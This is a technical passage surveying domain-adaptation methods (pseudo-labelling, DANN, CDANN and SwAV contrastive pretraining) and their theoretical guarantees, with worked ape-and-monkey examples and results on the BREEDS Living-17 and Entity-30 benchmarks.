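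Xie and colleagues used 300 million unlabelled images. They dropped images whose predicted class had a probability of 0.3 or less, and balanced the rest so that every class had 130,000 images, duplicating some where necessary. After three rounds, their largest network reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.5% for the same network without the unlabelled images. Their labelled data covered every ImageNet class, so the teacher was much better than any source-trained teacher could be on the new subclasses in BREEDS.

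*SENTRY* (2020) describes a domain-adaptation method that replaces the confidence threshold with a test of agreement. The network classifies several altered views of a target image, and training makes it more confident about the image if the predictions agree and less confident if they disagree. In the paper's experiments, 75–80% of the predictions that passed the test were correct, so training reinforced a wrong answer in the other 20–25%. The test misses mistakes that the network makes on every view, such as calling a chimpanzee a monkey.

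### Gorillas gained, chimpanzees lost

As an example of how this can go wrong, suppose a source-trained network labels 60% of the gorilla photographs "ape" and 40% "bear", and labels 40% of the chimpanzee photographs "ape" and 60% "monkey". Suppose also that each subclass is tightly connected, with chains of overlapping views linking all its photographs and none leading outside it. A network that gives overlapping views the same label must then give every photograph in a subclass the same label.

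Let $q_{jk}$ be the share of subclass $j$ that starts with label $k$. Giving the whole subclass label $k$ contradicts a share $1 - q_{jk}$ of its pseudo-labels, so the best fit is the label that was most common at the start. If most gorillas start with the label "ape" and most chimpanzees with "monkey", the best fit labels every gorilla "ape" and every chimpanzee "monkey".

| | Correct at the start (%) | Correct at the end (%) |
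|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | 60 | 100 |
| Chimpanzees | 40 | 0 |
| Average, equal numbers | 50 | 50 |
| Average, four gorillas to one chimpanzee | 56 | 80 |

If gorillas and chimpanzees are equally common, average accuracy stays the same, even though the network has gained one subclass and lost the other. If gorillas are more common, average accuracy rises by 24 points while accuracy on chimpanzees falls to zero. Living-17 has 34 target subclasses of equal size, so a 40-point drop on chimpanzees would lower overall accuracy by only 40/34, or about 1.2 points, which is less than the test set's margin of error.

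The most common label in a connected group of images prevails, even without a majority. If the wrong labels for chimpanzees were split evenly between "monkey" and "bear", at 30% each, "ape" would prevail with 40%. Pseudo-labelling therefore amplifies errors when most of a connected group shares the same wrong label, and corrects them when the errors are scattered.

A confidence threshold can change the outcome of pseudo-labelling, because only the predictions that pass it become training labels. Suppose a model labels 60% of gorilla photographs "ape" and 40% "bear", and that 10% of the "ape" predictions and 30% of the "bear" predictions pass the threshold. The training data then contain 6% of all gorilla photographs as apes and 12% as bears, so the model learns to classify gorillas as bears.

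### When correct neighbours outweigh mistakes

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, worked out conditions under which training on pseudo-labels must remove errors. Let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ be the set of altered views of an image $x$, including images that differ very slightly from those views. Two images are neighbours if these sets overlap, and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the set of all neighbours of images in a set $V$. A class with distribution $P_i$ satisfies *expansion* with factor $c > 1$ if, for every set $V$ up to a given size,

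$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}.$$

In other words, no small part of the class is cut off from the rest. A second condition, *separation*, requires that images from different classes rarely have overlapping views. The paper measures this by the inconsistency of a classifier $g$, the probability that some view of an image gets a different label from the image itself:

$$R_{\mathcal{B}}(g) = \Pr\big[\exists\, x' \in \mathcal{B}(x) : g(x') \ne g(x)\big].$$

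Separation means that this is less than a small number $\mu$ for the correct labelling $g^*$.

Under expansion, a small set of wrongly labelled images has many correctly labelled neighbours. A classifier that keeps the wrong labels and stays consistent must also mislabel those neighbours, which makes it fit the pseudo-labels worse than if it had corrected the mistakes. For a classifier $\hat g$ that best balances fit and consistency, Wei and colleagues prove

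$$\text{Err}(\hat g) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(g_{\text{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where $g_{\text{pl}}$ is the model that supplied the pseudo-labels. Here $c$ is the smaller of the expansion factor and $1/\bar a$, with $\bar a$ the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. If 10% are wrong in every class, the expansion factor is 10 and $\mu$ is negligible, the bound on the final error is 2.2%.

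The theorem requires $\bar a$ to be below one third and the expansion factor to be above 3. The ape example breaks both conditions. Half of the pseudo-labels for apes are wrong, and the mislabelled chimpanzees make up 30% of the target apes. All their neighbours are chimpanzees, which make up 50% of the target apes, so the mislabelled set can grow by a factor of at most 1.67. The first condition also fails for standard training on Living-17, because an average error of 42% means at least one superclass has more than a third of its images misclassified. Pseudo-labelling may still work in such cases, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

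### Labels that cross from source to target

Cai and colleagues start from the labelled source images, where the network is much more accurate. They divide the source into groups $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and the target into groups $T_1, \dots, T_m$, where $S_i$ and $T_i$ have the same correct label $y_i$. Orangutans might pair with gorillas, and gibbons with chimpanzees. The groups can be much finer, such as poodles eating dog food and Labradors eating meat. The learner does not need to know the pairing, which appears only in the analysis.

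Their first condition concerns a teacher $g_{\text{tc}}$, which can be a network trained on the source. In every source group, the correct label must be more common among its predictions than any other label by a margin $\gamma > 0$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim S_i}[g_{\text{tc}}(x) = y_i] \ge \Pr_{x \sim S_i}[g_{\text{tc}}(x) = k] + \gamma \quad \text{for every } k \ne y_i.$$

The teacher may be wrong on every target image. The second condition is that no target group is more than $r$ times as common as its source partner. The third is expansion by a factor $c > 1$ within each combined group $S_i \cup T_i$, for sets of up to half the group's size. This links the new subclass to the old one, since without it the images in $T_i$ could not be neighbours of those in $S_i$. The correct labelling must also have an inconsistency below $\mu$ on an equal mixture of source and target images.

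The learner chooses the classifier $g$ that agrees best with the teacher on the source, among those with $R_{\mathcal{B}}(g) \le \mu$. Cai and colleagues prove an upper limit on its target error $\epsilon_T(g)$:

$$\epsilon_T(g) \le \frac{8 r \mu}{\gamma} \cdot \max\left(3,\, \frac{c+1}{c-1}\right).$$

If old and new subclasses are well connected and images with different correct labels almost never have overlapping views, the classifier labels nearly all target images correctly. The teacher's accuracy on the target does not appear in the bound. With $c = 2$, $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.001$, the error is at most 4.8%. Raising $\mu$ to 0.02 raises the bound to 96%, which is almost no guarantee.

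For the main step of the proof, suppose there are two labels and $c$ is at most 2. In each combined group, take the images that $g$ labels consistently but differently from most of the group, and let $m$ be their total probability. A neighbour outside this set shares a view with an image inside it, so $g$ must be inconsistent on that neighbour. Inconsistent images have a total probability of at most $\mu$, and expansion requires these neighbours to have a total probability of at least $(c-1)m$. Hence $m \le \mu/(c-1)$, and almost every group has a single label throughout. Because $g$ agrees with the teacher on the source, this label is correct for most groups.

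In the ape example, a link to the source could correct the chimpanzees' labels. Suppose overlapping views connect them to an equal number of labelled gibbons. All the gibbons and 40% of the chimpanzees have the label "ape", so it is the majority label, with 70% of the combined group. If overlapping views connected the chimpanzees to source monkeys instead, the correct labelling would be inconsistent and $\mu$ would be large. In the imagined world where gorillas are bears, $\mu$ is also large if gorillas are neighbours of orangutans, so the theorem does not cover that world.

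The guarantee still allows whole groups to be mislabelled, as Cai and colleagues point out, because it limits only their total size. Each target subclass is 2.9% of Living-17, so an error bound of 4.8% allows every example in one subclass to be mislabelled.

Other unlabelled images can also link old and new subclasses. Cai and colleagues extend their theorem to a third dataset that covers both source and target. For example, unlabelled photographs of siamangs might connect gibbons to chimpanzees even if no views of the two overlapped.

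### The test on Entity-30

A crop of a gorilla photograph will almost never match a crop of an orangutan photograph pixel by pixel. But the theory also works with distances between features, so Cai and colleagues looked for features that might place related animals close together. They started with a ResNet-50 trained with SwAV on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, which included the target subclasses. SwAV groups images into clusters and trains the network to assign different views of an image to the same cluster.

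The researchers made a random split of Entity-30 with 157,487 labelled source images and 150,341 unlabelled target images. They compared FixMatch with source-only training and two feature-alignment methods, DANN and MDD, starting every method from SwAV features. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 91.9 | 56.7 |
| DANN | 92.8 | 61.0 |
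| MDD | 92.7 | 64.0 |
| FixMatch | 90.9 | 72.6 |

FixMatch beat source-only training by about 16 points and MDD by almost 9. The source-only model got around 43% of its target predictions wrong, too many for the theorem of Wei and colleagues to apply, but FixMatch still improved on this starting model. FixMatch's target accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points compared with 4.6 for DANN.

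Part of the gain came from distribution alignment, which pushes the predictions towards the same class proportions as the labelled data. Without it, FixMatch reached 68.5%. If a network calls chimpanzees monkeys, it predicts too few apes and too many monkeys, and distribution alignment works against this. The superclasses in this test were about equally common in source and target, so the alignment pushed towards the right proportions, but it could do harm under label-proportion shift.

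The comparison favoured FixMatch in other ways. FixMatch started from the finished source-only model and trained for another 30 epochs. The researchers tried three weights for its unlabelled loss but ran DANN and MDD with default settings. The 8.6-point lead over MDD may therefore overstate the advantage of pseudo-labelling, though the gain over source-only training is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

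The result fits the theory but does not test its conditions, because Cai and colleagues did not measure expansion or inconsistency on Entity-30. FixMatch also differs from the algorithm in the theorem, since it trains on target pseudo-labels and penalises inconsistency only on random views. The reported accuracy is an average over 120 target subclasses, so it does not show whether the method failed on any of them.

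### Subclasses that get worse

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, looked for such losses in semi-supervised learning. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, using 20 broad labels, and then measured accuracy on each of the 100 finer classes. They tested MixMatch and UDA, two relatives of FixMatch, and summarised the effect on each class by a *benefit ratio*:

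$$\text{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The three accuracies come from training with unlabelled data, training on the few labelled images alone, and training with labels for everything. A ratio of 1 means that the unlabelled images helped as much as labelled ones would have, and a negative ratio means that they lowered accuracy. If full labels gave 100% accuracy in the ape example, the ratio would be 1 for gorillas and −0.67 for chimpanzees.

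Finer classes with higher starting accuracy tended to benefit more, and some of the others had negative ratios. The classes were equally common in the data, so rarity does not explain this. The labelled images came from the same distribution as the test images, which makes the task easier than BREEDS. Networks on BREEDS start with very uneven accuracy on the new subclasses, so similar losses seem likely there.

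In another experiment, on toxic online comments, Zhu and colleagues reduced the harm by balancing the groups and increasing the labelled data from 400 to 800 comments. The number of groups with negative ratios fell from three of eight to none. Under subclass shift, a learner cannot use this approach because it has no labelled examples of the new subclasses.

### Measuring and weakening the assumptions

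Both theorems use a strict form of consistency, in which an image counts as inconsistent if even one of its views is labelled differently. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) relaxes this condition. Its bounds allow every image to have some badly classified views, as long as most images share a label with most of their neighbours, but they require a more robust form of expansion that does not rely on a few rare links.

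They also estimated expansion on real data, using film reviews. A crude rule labelled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it used "horrible" more often. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and used automatic paraphrases as neighbours. For negative reviews, the estimated expansion was 0.85 on their scale, and the error fell from 11% in the rule's labels to 4% in the classifier's predictions. For positive reviews, expansion was 0.50 and the error rose from 33% to 35%. These results match the theory, but they cover only two classes, and the one with weaker expansion also started with many more errors. Measuring expansion also requires correct labels, so a learner with unlabelled gorillas could not use it to decide whether to trust its pseudo-labels.

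In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied a strong pretrained model that learns from a weaker model's pseudo-labels when a minority group forms a share $\eta_\ell$ of the labelled data and $\eta_u$ of the unlabelled data. In their mathematical model, the strong model always beats the weak one when these shares are equal and there are enough pseudo-labels. When the shares differ, it may fail even with unlimited pseudo-labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ grows. Experiments on image benchmarks supported this pattern. Subclass shift involves a large change in shares, with gorillas going from zero to about half of the apes. However, the theory is for a simplified regression problem and does not predict accuracy on BREEDS.

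Liu and colleagues improved results by retraining the strong model on its most confident predictions. That could help with scattered errors, but it would not correct the label for chimpanzees that the model confidently calls monkeys. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) uses a network of linked items first labelled by a language model, and raises the confidence threshold in clusters where those labels seem less reliable. A similar rule for Living-17 would need an estimate of how often "monkey" is wrong among photographs that resemble chimpanzees, which source labels do not directly provide.

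Constantly updating the pseudo-labels can also destabilise training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes language models that learned mathematics by treating their own most common answer as correct. Training could collapse because it increasingly rewarded agreement, even on wrong answers. Taking the answers from a fixed earlier version of the model made training much more stable, with similar performance. Noisy Student also keeps its teacher fixed within each round, whereas FixMatch does not. However, a fixed teacher would not have helped with the chimpanzees in the example, because most of their labels were wrong from the start.

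Some recent work extends the theory to other data but does not test it on unseen subclasses. *Bridging Domain Adaptation and Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites the theorem of Cai and colleagues and finds that label propagation beats feature alignment on a molecular dataset. That test used a label-proportion shift, with the ratio of negative to positive examples changing from 1:2 in the source to 2:1 in the target.

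*Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives a narrower guarantee, for methods that adapt a model without access to its source data. The guarantee bounds errors only among target examples that have confident predictions and similarly labelled neighbours, and it assumes that the source model's probabilities for those examples are close to the true ones. The paper notes that without some assumption of this kind about the target, unlabelled examples are not enough to establish that a pseudo-label is correct.

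## Domain-adversarial training and contrastive pretraining on Living-17 and Entity-30

Pseudo-labelling starts from predictions that are often wrong for the new subclasses. Feature alignment needs no predicted labels for the target and instead makes source and target features similar. The reason to expect this to work is a theorem that Shai Ben-David and several co-authors first published in 2006, before the impossibility theorems.

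### Three terms that limit target error

Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, and let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target. The theorem uses two more quantities:

$$d = \max_{h, h' \in \mathcal H} \Big| \Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \Big|, \qquad e^* = \min_{h \in \mathcal H} \big[\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h)\big].$$

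The first, $d$, measures how different the two distributions look to classifiers in $\mathcal H$. It is large if some pair of classifiers agrees on most source images but disagrees on many target images. The second, $e^*$, is the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve on source and target together. For every $h$ in $\mathcal H$,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d + e^*.$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest total error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most $d$ more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, with a source error of 8%, $d = 0.10$ and $e^* = 0.05$, the target error is at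 most 23%.

A learner can estimate the first term from labelled source images and the second from unlabelled images. Any two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give a rule for guessing where an image came from, which is to answer "target" wherever they disagree. If $d$ is large, some rule of this kind does much better than chance. So the learner can train a *domain classifier* to tell source from target, using a family of classifiers that includes all such rules. If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of $e_{\text{dom}}$ on equal numbers of source and target images, then $d \le 1 - 2e_{\text{dom}}$. An error rate of 50% means $d$ is zero, while an error rate of 10% allows $d$ to be as high as 0.8.

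The third term, $e^*$, depends on target labels, so an unsupervised learner cannot estimate it.

### Training against a domain classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training method. Their network, DANN, has three parts. A feature extractor $\phi$ computes each image's features, a classifier $h$ predicts the superclass from them, and a domain classifier $c$ predicts from the same features whether the image came from the source or the target. Training looks for

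$$\min_{\phi,\, h} \; \max_{c} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\ell(h(\phi(x)), y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{S \cup T}\big[\ell(c(\phi(x)), s)\big],$$

where $s$ records which distribution $x$ came from and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second loss. The domain classifier learns to make its own loss small. The feature extractor learns to make that loss large while keeping the superclass loss small. These two aims correspond to the second and first terms of the bound.

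In each training step, labelled source images and unlabelled target images pass through $\phi$. The superclass loss uses only the source images, while the domain loss uses all of them. Training software normally adjusts every part of a network to reduce the loss, so Ganin and colleagues placed a *gradient reversal layer* between $\phi$ and $c$. This layer passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the correction sent back from $c$ to $\phi$, so that training adjusts $\phi$ to make source and target harder to tell apart.

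For example, the domain classifier might recognise many target images by their combination of black fur and a primate's face. DANN would then weaken the features that reveal this combination, and a gorilla's features would move closer to those of some source animal. If that animal is an orangutan, the label classifier is more likely to classify the gorilla correctly.

Ganin and colleagues illustrated DANN with points on a plane. The source was a pair of interlocking half-moons, each with its own label and 150 points. The target was the same pair rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. A small network trained only on the source misclassified some of the target points, while DANN classified all of them correctly. This rotation leaves most of each target moon close to the source moon with the same label, so the easiest way to merge the two distributions is probably also the correct one. This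 may not be true for photographs of new subclasses.

### Apes matched with monkeys

If we consider only the apes and monkeys of Living-17, and assume they are equally common in both source and target, a flexible feature extractor could send every image to one of two points, $z_1$ and $z_2$, as follows.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
| Monkeys | $z_2$ | $z_1$ |

Half of the source images and half of the target images are now at each point, so the domain classifier can do no better than chance. The superclass classifier labels $z_1$ "ape" and $z_2$ "monkey". These labels are right for every source image, so both of DANN's losses are as good as they can be, but they are wrong for every target image.

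The bound still holds because its third term, $e^*$, has grown. On the original photographs, which probably allow a good joint classifier, $e^*$ would be close to zero. On these features, any label that is right for the source images at a point is wrong for the target images there, so $e^*$ equals 1. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that this term depends on the learned features and that researchers often ignore it.

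Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a numerical example of the same failure. Their source points lie evenly between −1 and 0, and their target points lie evenly between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 for points between −½ and 1½, and 0 for the rest, so a single interval classifies everything correctly. Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source point and subtract 1 from every target point. Both distributions fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and nothing distinguishes them. But the source points with label 1 are in the upper half of the interval, and the target points with label 1 are in the lower half. For every classifier $h$ on these features,

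$$\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h) = 1,$$

so lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

A feature extractor that replaced each target point $x$ with $2 - x$ would have solved the problem. The target would again fill the interval from 0 to 1, but in reverse order, and its labels would match those of the source. Both solutions align the distributions perfectly and allow zero source error, so DANN's objective does not favor the correct one. With 17 equally common superclasses, only one of about 356 trillion one-to-one matchings between target and source superclasses is correct.

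The example also shows that alignment can break the covariate shift assumption. The assumption holds trivially in the original features, but after alignment the source and target occupy the same interval with opposite labels.

Alignment can also raise $e^*$ by discarding information. In *Robust Domain Adaptation*, Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) compare two feature extractors, one of which supports every classifier that the other does and possibly more. The less expressive one has an equal or smaller $d$ and an equal or larger $e^*$. For example, a network that ignores fur colour may represent gorillas and orangutans more similarly, but it also has less information for separating gorillas from brown bears. Bouvier and colleagues note that, in practice, the decrease in $d$ is not guaranteed to exceed the increase in $e^*$.

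A real network will not necessarily swap apes and monkeys. Training changes the features gradually, and researchers often start DANN from a source-trained network that already classifies most target images correctly. Small changes would then tend to move a new ape towards the old apes it already resembles.

Subclasses that start in the wrong region of feature space are harder. If most chimpanzees start among the source monkeys, the monkey region contains too many target images and the ape region too few. The domain classifier can detect this imbalance, and DANN can correct it by moving some target images from the monkey region to the ape region. Moving the chimpanzees would be correct, but moving an equal number of target monkeys would make the error worse. The alignment loss is the same in both cases, so the result depends on which images the network can move more easily.

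Alignment also has a problem when superclass frequencies differ between source and target. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one of two labels makes up half of the source and nine-tenths of the target. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier using them predicts that label equally often in both, so its source and target error rates must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. The superclasses in Living-17 are equally common, so this problem does not arise there.

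Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three digit datasets, two of handwriting and one of house numbers, in which the ten digits occur at different rates. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This pattern fits their theory, but the experiment did not rule out other causes, such as the network matching one digit in the source with a different digit in the target.

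### Showing the predictions to the domain classifier

In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave the domain classifier the network's class predictions as well as its features, to make mismatches between classes easier to detect. They called the method CDAN, but it appears as CDANN in later comparisons, including RLSbench.

For each image, CDANN multiplies every feature in $f = \phi(x)$ by every predicted superclass probability in $g$ and gives the resulting table, $f \otimes g$, to the domain classifier. If the network assigns "ape" a probability of 1, the "ape" column contains the image's features and every other column contains zeros. The domain classifier can therefore compare source and target images within each predicted superclass, whereas DANN's domain classifier has to compare them using features from all the superclasses mixed together.

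ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with 17 superclasses the table has 34,816 entries. When the table would have more than 4,096 entries, Long and colleagues replace it with a shorter list computed from random combinations of $f$ and $g$. Another version of the method gives images with confident predictions more weight in the domain loss.

CDANN is still used for other kinds of shift. For example, *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies both DANN and CDANN to sound recordings from different devices and describes CDANN's alignment as more effective.

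Conditioning on predictions does not rule out the swap between apes and monkeys. In the earlier table, the target apes and source monkeys are both at $z_2$, where the network predicts "monkey". The domain classifier receives the same features and prediction for both groups, so it still cannot tell them apart. The same is true whenever the features match perfectly, because the prediction is calculated from the features and adds no information. CDANN can still help a domain classifier of limited power find mismatches it would otherwise miss. But like pseudo-labelling, it depends on the network's predictions for the target, so if the network confidently labels chimpanzees as monkeys, CDANN compares them with source monkeys.

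### Eight images in a ring

In Proposition 3, Shen and colleagues construct an example in which standard training and DANN can both fail while contrastive pretraining succeeds. The example has eight inputs and two labels, such as ape and monkey. The inputs form four pairs, each with one ape and one monkey, arranged in a ring. Only the first pair belongs to the source domain. Augmentation can turn an image into the other member of its pair or into a member of a neighbouring pair, but never into one from the opposite pair. When an image is turned into a member of a neighbouring pair, its label is more likely to stay the same than to change.

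| Pair | Distribution | Reachable from the source? | Possible result of standard training or DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | source, labelled | yes | both correct |
| 2 | target | yes | both correct |
| 3 | target | no | both wrong |
| 4 | target | yes | both correct |

Standard training with augmentation uses altered views of pair 1. Some of these views coincide with images in pairs 2 and 4, usually with the correct label, so a classifier that minimises the loss labels those pairs correctly. No view of a labelled image coincides with an image in pair 3, so predictions there don't affect the loss. One minimiser swaps the two labels in pair 3 and gets two of the six target images wrong, an error rate of 1/3.

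DANN also uses the target images, but its objective still allows the bad solution. The feature extractor can send three of the apes and the monkey from pair 3 to $z_1$, and the other four images to $z_2$. After augmentation, one quarter of the images at each point come from the source and three quarters come from the target. The domain classifier does best by predicting these proportions for every image, and Shen and colleagues show that no feature extractor could make the classifier's loss higher. Both parts of DANN's objective are therefore optimal, but the target error is again 1/3.

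Contrastive pretraining uses the links among the target images. Pair 3 is linked to the source only through pairs 2 and 4. If the links between images with the same label are strong enough, one of the learned features has the same value for all four apes and the opposite value for all four monkeys. The other learned features are identical for the two labelled images, so a linear classifier trained on those images gives those features no weight and classifies all six target images correctly.

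The proposition shows that DANN's objective permits a bad solution, but not that DANN would find it. Solutions with no target errors have the same objective value, and a real network may be more likely to learn them because it tends to give similar photographs similar features. The proposition also leaves out pseudo-labelling, which can pass a label from pair 1 to pair 2 and then to pair 3 if the network makes consistent predictions for linked images.

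### Pretraining with SwAV

The contrastive method that Shen and colleagues tested on BREEDS has two stages. In the first, they pool all the source and target photographs without their labels and train a feature extractor on them. A contrastive loss has the general form

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[d_+(\phi(x), \phi(x^+))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d_-(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big],$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are altered views of the same photograph, $x'$ comes from a randomly chosen photograph, and $d_+$ and $d_-$ measure distance between features. Training makes the first distance small and the second large. Nothing in this loss refers to superclasses or to the difference between source and target.

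SwAV does this indirectly, using a set of learned reference points called prototypes. Each view gets a *code* that records which prototypes it is closest to. The network learns to predict each view's code from the other view's features. SwAV calculates the codes so that images spread evenly over the prototypes, which prevents the network from giving every image the same code. Shen and colleagues used 170 prototypes for Living-17 and 300 for Entity-30, or ten for each superclass.

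The views come from several crops of different sizes, with random flips, colour changes and blurring. Some crops keep just 8% of a picture and might show only a patch of dark fur or part of a hand.

In the second stage, the researchers added a new superclass classifier and trained it on the labelled source photographs. For Living-17, they also continued training the feature extractor for 100 epochs. Entity-30 is much larger, so they kept the features fixed and trained only the classifier.

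### Results on the two BREEDS tasks

Shen and colleagues compared this method with standard training, DANN and SENTRY, the pseudo-labelling method that tests whether predictions agree across views. They ran each of the other methods once with its usual augmentation and once with the stronger augmentation from SwAV. All the networks were ResNet-50s, and none started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which would already have been trained on the target subclasses. The scores are target accuracies in per cent.

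| Method | Living-17, standard augmentation | Living-17, strong augmentation | Entity-30, standard augmentation | Entity-30, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.2 | 63.3 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| DANN | 65.6 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| SENTRY | 75.5 | 74.5 | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| SwAV pretraining | – | 75.1 | – | 62.0 |

On Living-17, SwAV and SENTRY performed about equally well, with best scores that differed by 0.4 points, or seven of the 1,700 test photographs. On Entity-30, SwAV beat the next best method by 3.1 points. DANN improved on standard training in all four comparisons.

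Strong augmentation accounts for part of these gains. On Living-17, SwAV scored 15.0 points higher than standard training with standard augmentation. Strong augmentation alone raised standard training by 3.1 points, which leaves 11.8 points for the pretraining. DANN gained 5.4 points over standard training when both used standard augmentation, and 8.0 points when both used strong augmentation. Comparing DANN with strong augmentation to standard training with standard augmentation would give a gain of 11.1 points, which overstates the effect of alignment.

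On Entity-30, strong augmentation changed the accuracy of standard training and DANN by no more than 0.2 points, so the gains of about 5 points for DANN and 9.5 for SwAV must come from the methods themselves. It is unclear why augmentation helped on Living-17 but not on Entity-30. The DANN gain on Entity-30 is also fairly close to the 4.3 points that Cai and colleagues found on a different split, starting from SwAV features.

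SENTRY's "standard" augmentation already includes heavy random distortions, because the method needs different views to test agreement. This may be why SwAV's augmentation made little difference to SENTRY on Living-17. The same comparison can't be made for SwAV, because contrastive pretraining cannot work without augmentation and Shen and colleagues did not run it with weaker views.

### Which images does the pretraining need?

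SwAV could help because contrastive learning produces better features in general, or because the pretraining data includes the new subclasses. Shen and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by pretraining on the source photographs alone, the target photographs alone, and both. They trained the classifier on source labels each time.

| Photographs used for pretraining | Living-17 (%) | Entity-30 (%) |
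|---|---|---|
| Source only | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Target only | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| Source and target | 75.1 | 62.0 |

With source photographs only, SwAV did no better than standard training with strong augmentation, which scored 63.3% on Living-17 and 52.5% on Entity-30. Contrastive learning on gibbons and orangutans, for example, did not produce a representation of apes that also covered gorillas. Almost all of the gain depended on unlabelled photographs of the new subclasses.

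Switching from source to target photographs raised accuracy by 7.7 points on Living-17 and 8.0 on Entity-30, with about the same number of photographs. Using both sets raised accuracy further but also doubled the amount of data, so the extra gain may come partly from the larger training set.

This is consistent with the finding of Garg and colleagues that source-only pretraining can improve pseudo-labelling. The second stage of their method used the target photographs, so their model was also trained on images of the new subclasses before the test.

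The result also holds when MoCo-V3, another contrastive method, replaces SwAV. MoCo-V3 reached 74.9% on Living-17 and 63.0% on Entity-30 after pretraining on both sets of photographs.

### How firm is the ranking?

The main table gives the accuracy of each network at the end of training. Shen and colleagues also report results from keeping the version of DANN or SENTRY with the highest source accuracy, and from shortening the initial phase of standard training so that all methods run for similar numbers of epochs. These scores are for standard augmentation, except for SwAV.

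| Method | Living-17 (%) | Entity-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SwAV pretraining | 75.1 | 62.0 |
| SENTRY, end of training | 75.5 | 56.1 |
| SENTRY, best source accuracy | 79.2 | 63.5 |
| SENTRY, shorter training | 60.7 | 54.7 |
| DANN, end of training | 65.6 | 57.5 |
| DANN, best source accuracy | 67.4 | 53.3 |
| DANN, shorter training | 65.7 | 55.9 |

SENTRY beat SwAV on both tasks when its training was stopped at the best source accuracy. This stopping rule needs no target labels, so it could be used in practice. SwAV might also have improved with a stopping rule, but Shen and colleagues used its final checkpoint throughout.

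Shortening the initial training phase for DANN and SENTRY favours SwAV. In the main comparison, DANN and SENTRY started from a network with 500 epochs of standard training and then trained for another 400, while SwAV needed 400 epochs of pretraining and 100 on labelled data. When the researchers cut the initial phase to between 100 and 150 epochs, SENTRY fell by almost 15 points on Living-17, to about the level of standard training. Strong augmentation reduced the drop, but SwAV still led every other method by at least 5 points on both tasks. SENTRY learns from its own predictions, which are worse when it starts from a weaker network. DANN depended much less on the length of the initial phase.

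DANN was more sensitive to the stopping rule. On Entity-30, choosing the checkpoint with the best source accuracy removed nearly all of DANN's gain over standard training. Source accuracy does not measure whether new subclasses have moved towards the right superclass, as the swap between apes and monkeys shows.

Shen and colleagues chose the learning rates of DANN and SENTRY by accuracy on the target test set, which requires target labels. Garg and colleagues write in RLSbench that many studies break the "unsupervised contract" in a similar way. The practice probably raised the scores of both methods. It did not help SwAV, whose settings were chosen without labels, using the pretraining loss on Living-17. SwAV's lead over DANN is therefore unlikely to result from unequal tuning, though DANN's gain over standard training may be somewhat inflated.

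The method used to fit the final classifier also affects accuracy. *Beyond Separability* (2022) used a related contrastive loss on the same two tasks. An ordinary linear classifier on the pretrained features reached only 54.7% on Living-17 and 46.4% on Entity-30. Calculating the classifier differently from the same source labels raised these scores to 72.0% and 65.1%, though it lowered source accuracy. The 65.1% on Entity-30 is higher than SwAV's 62.0%, which also came from a linear classifier on fixed features. A contrastive method can therefore score low because of its classifier, even when its features already separate the new subclasses well.

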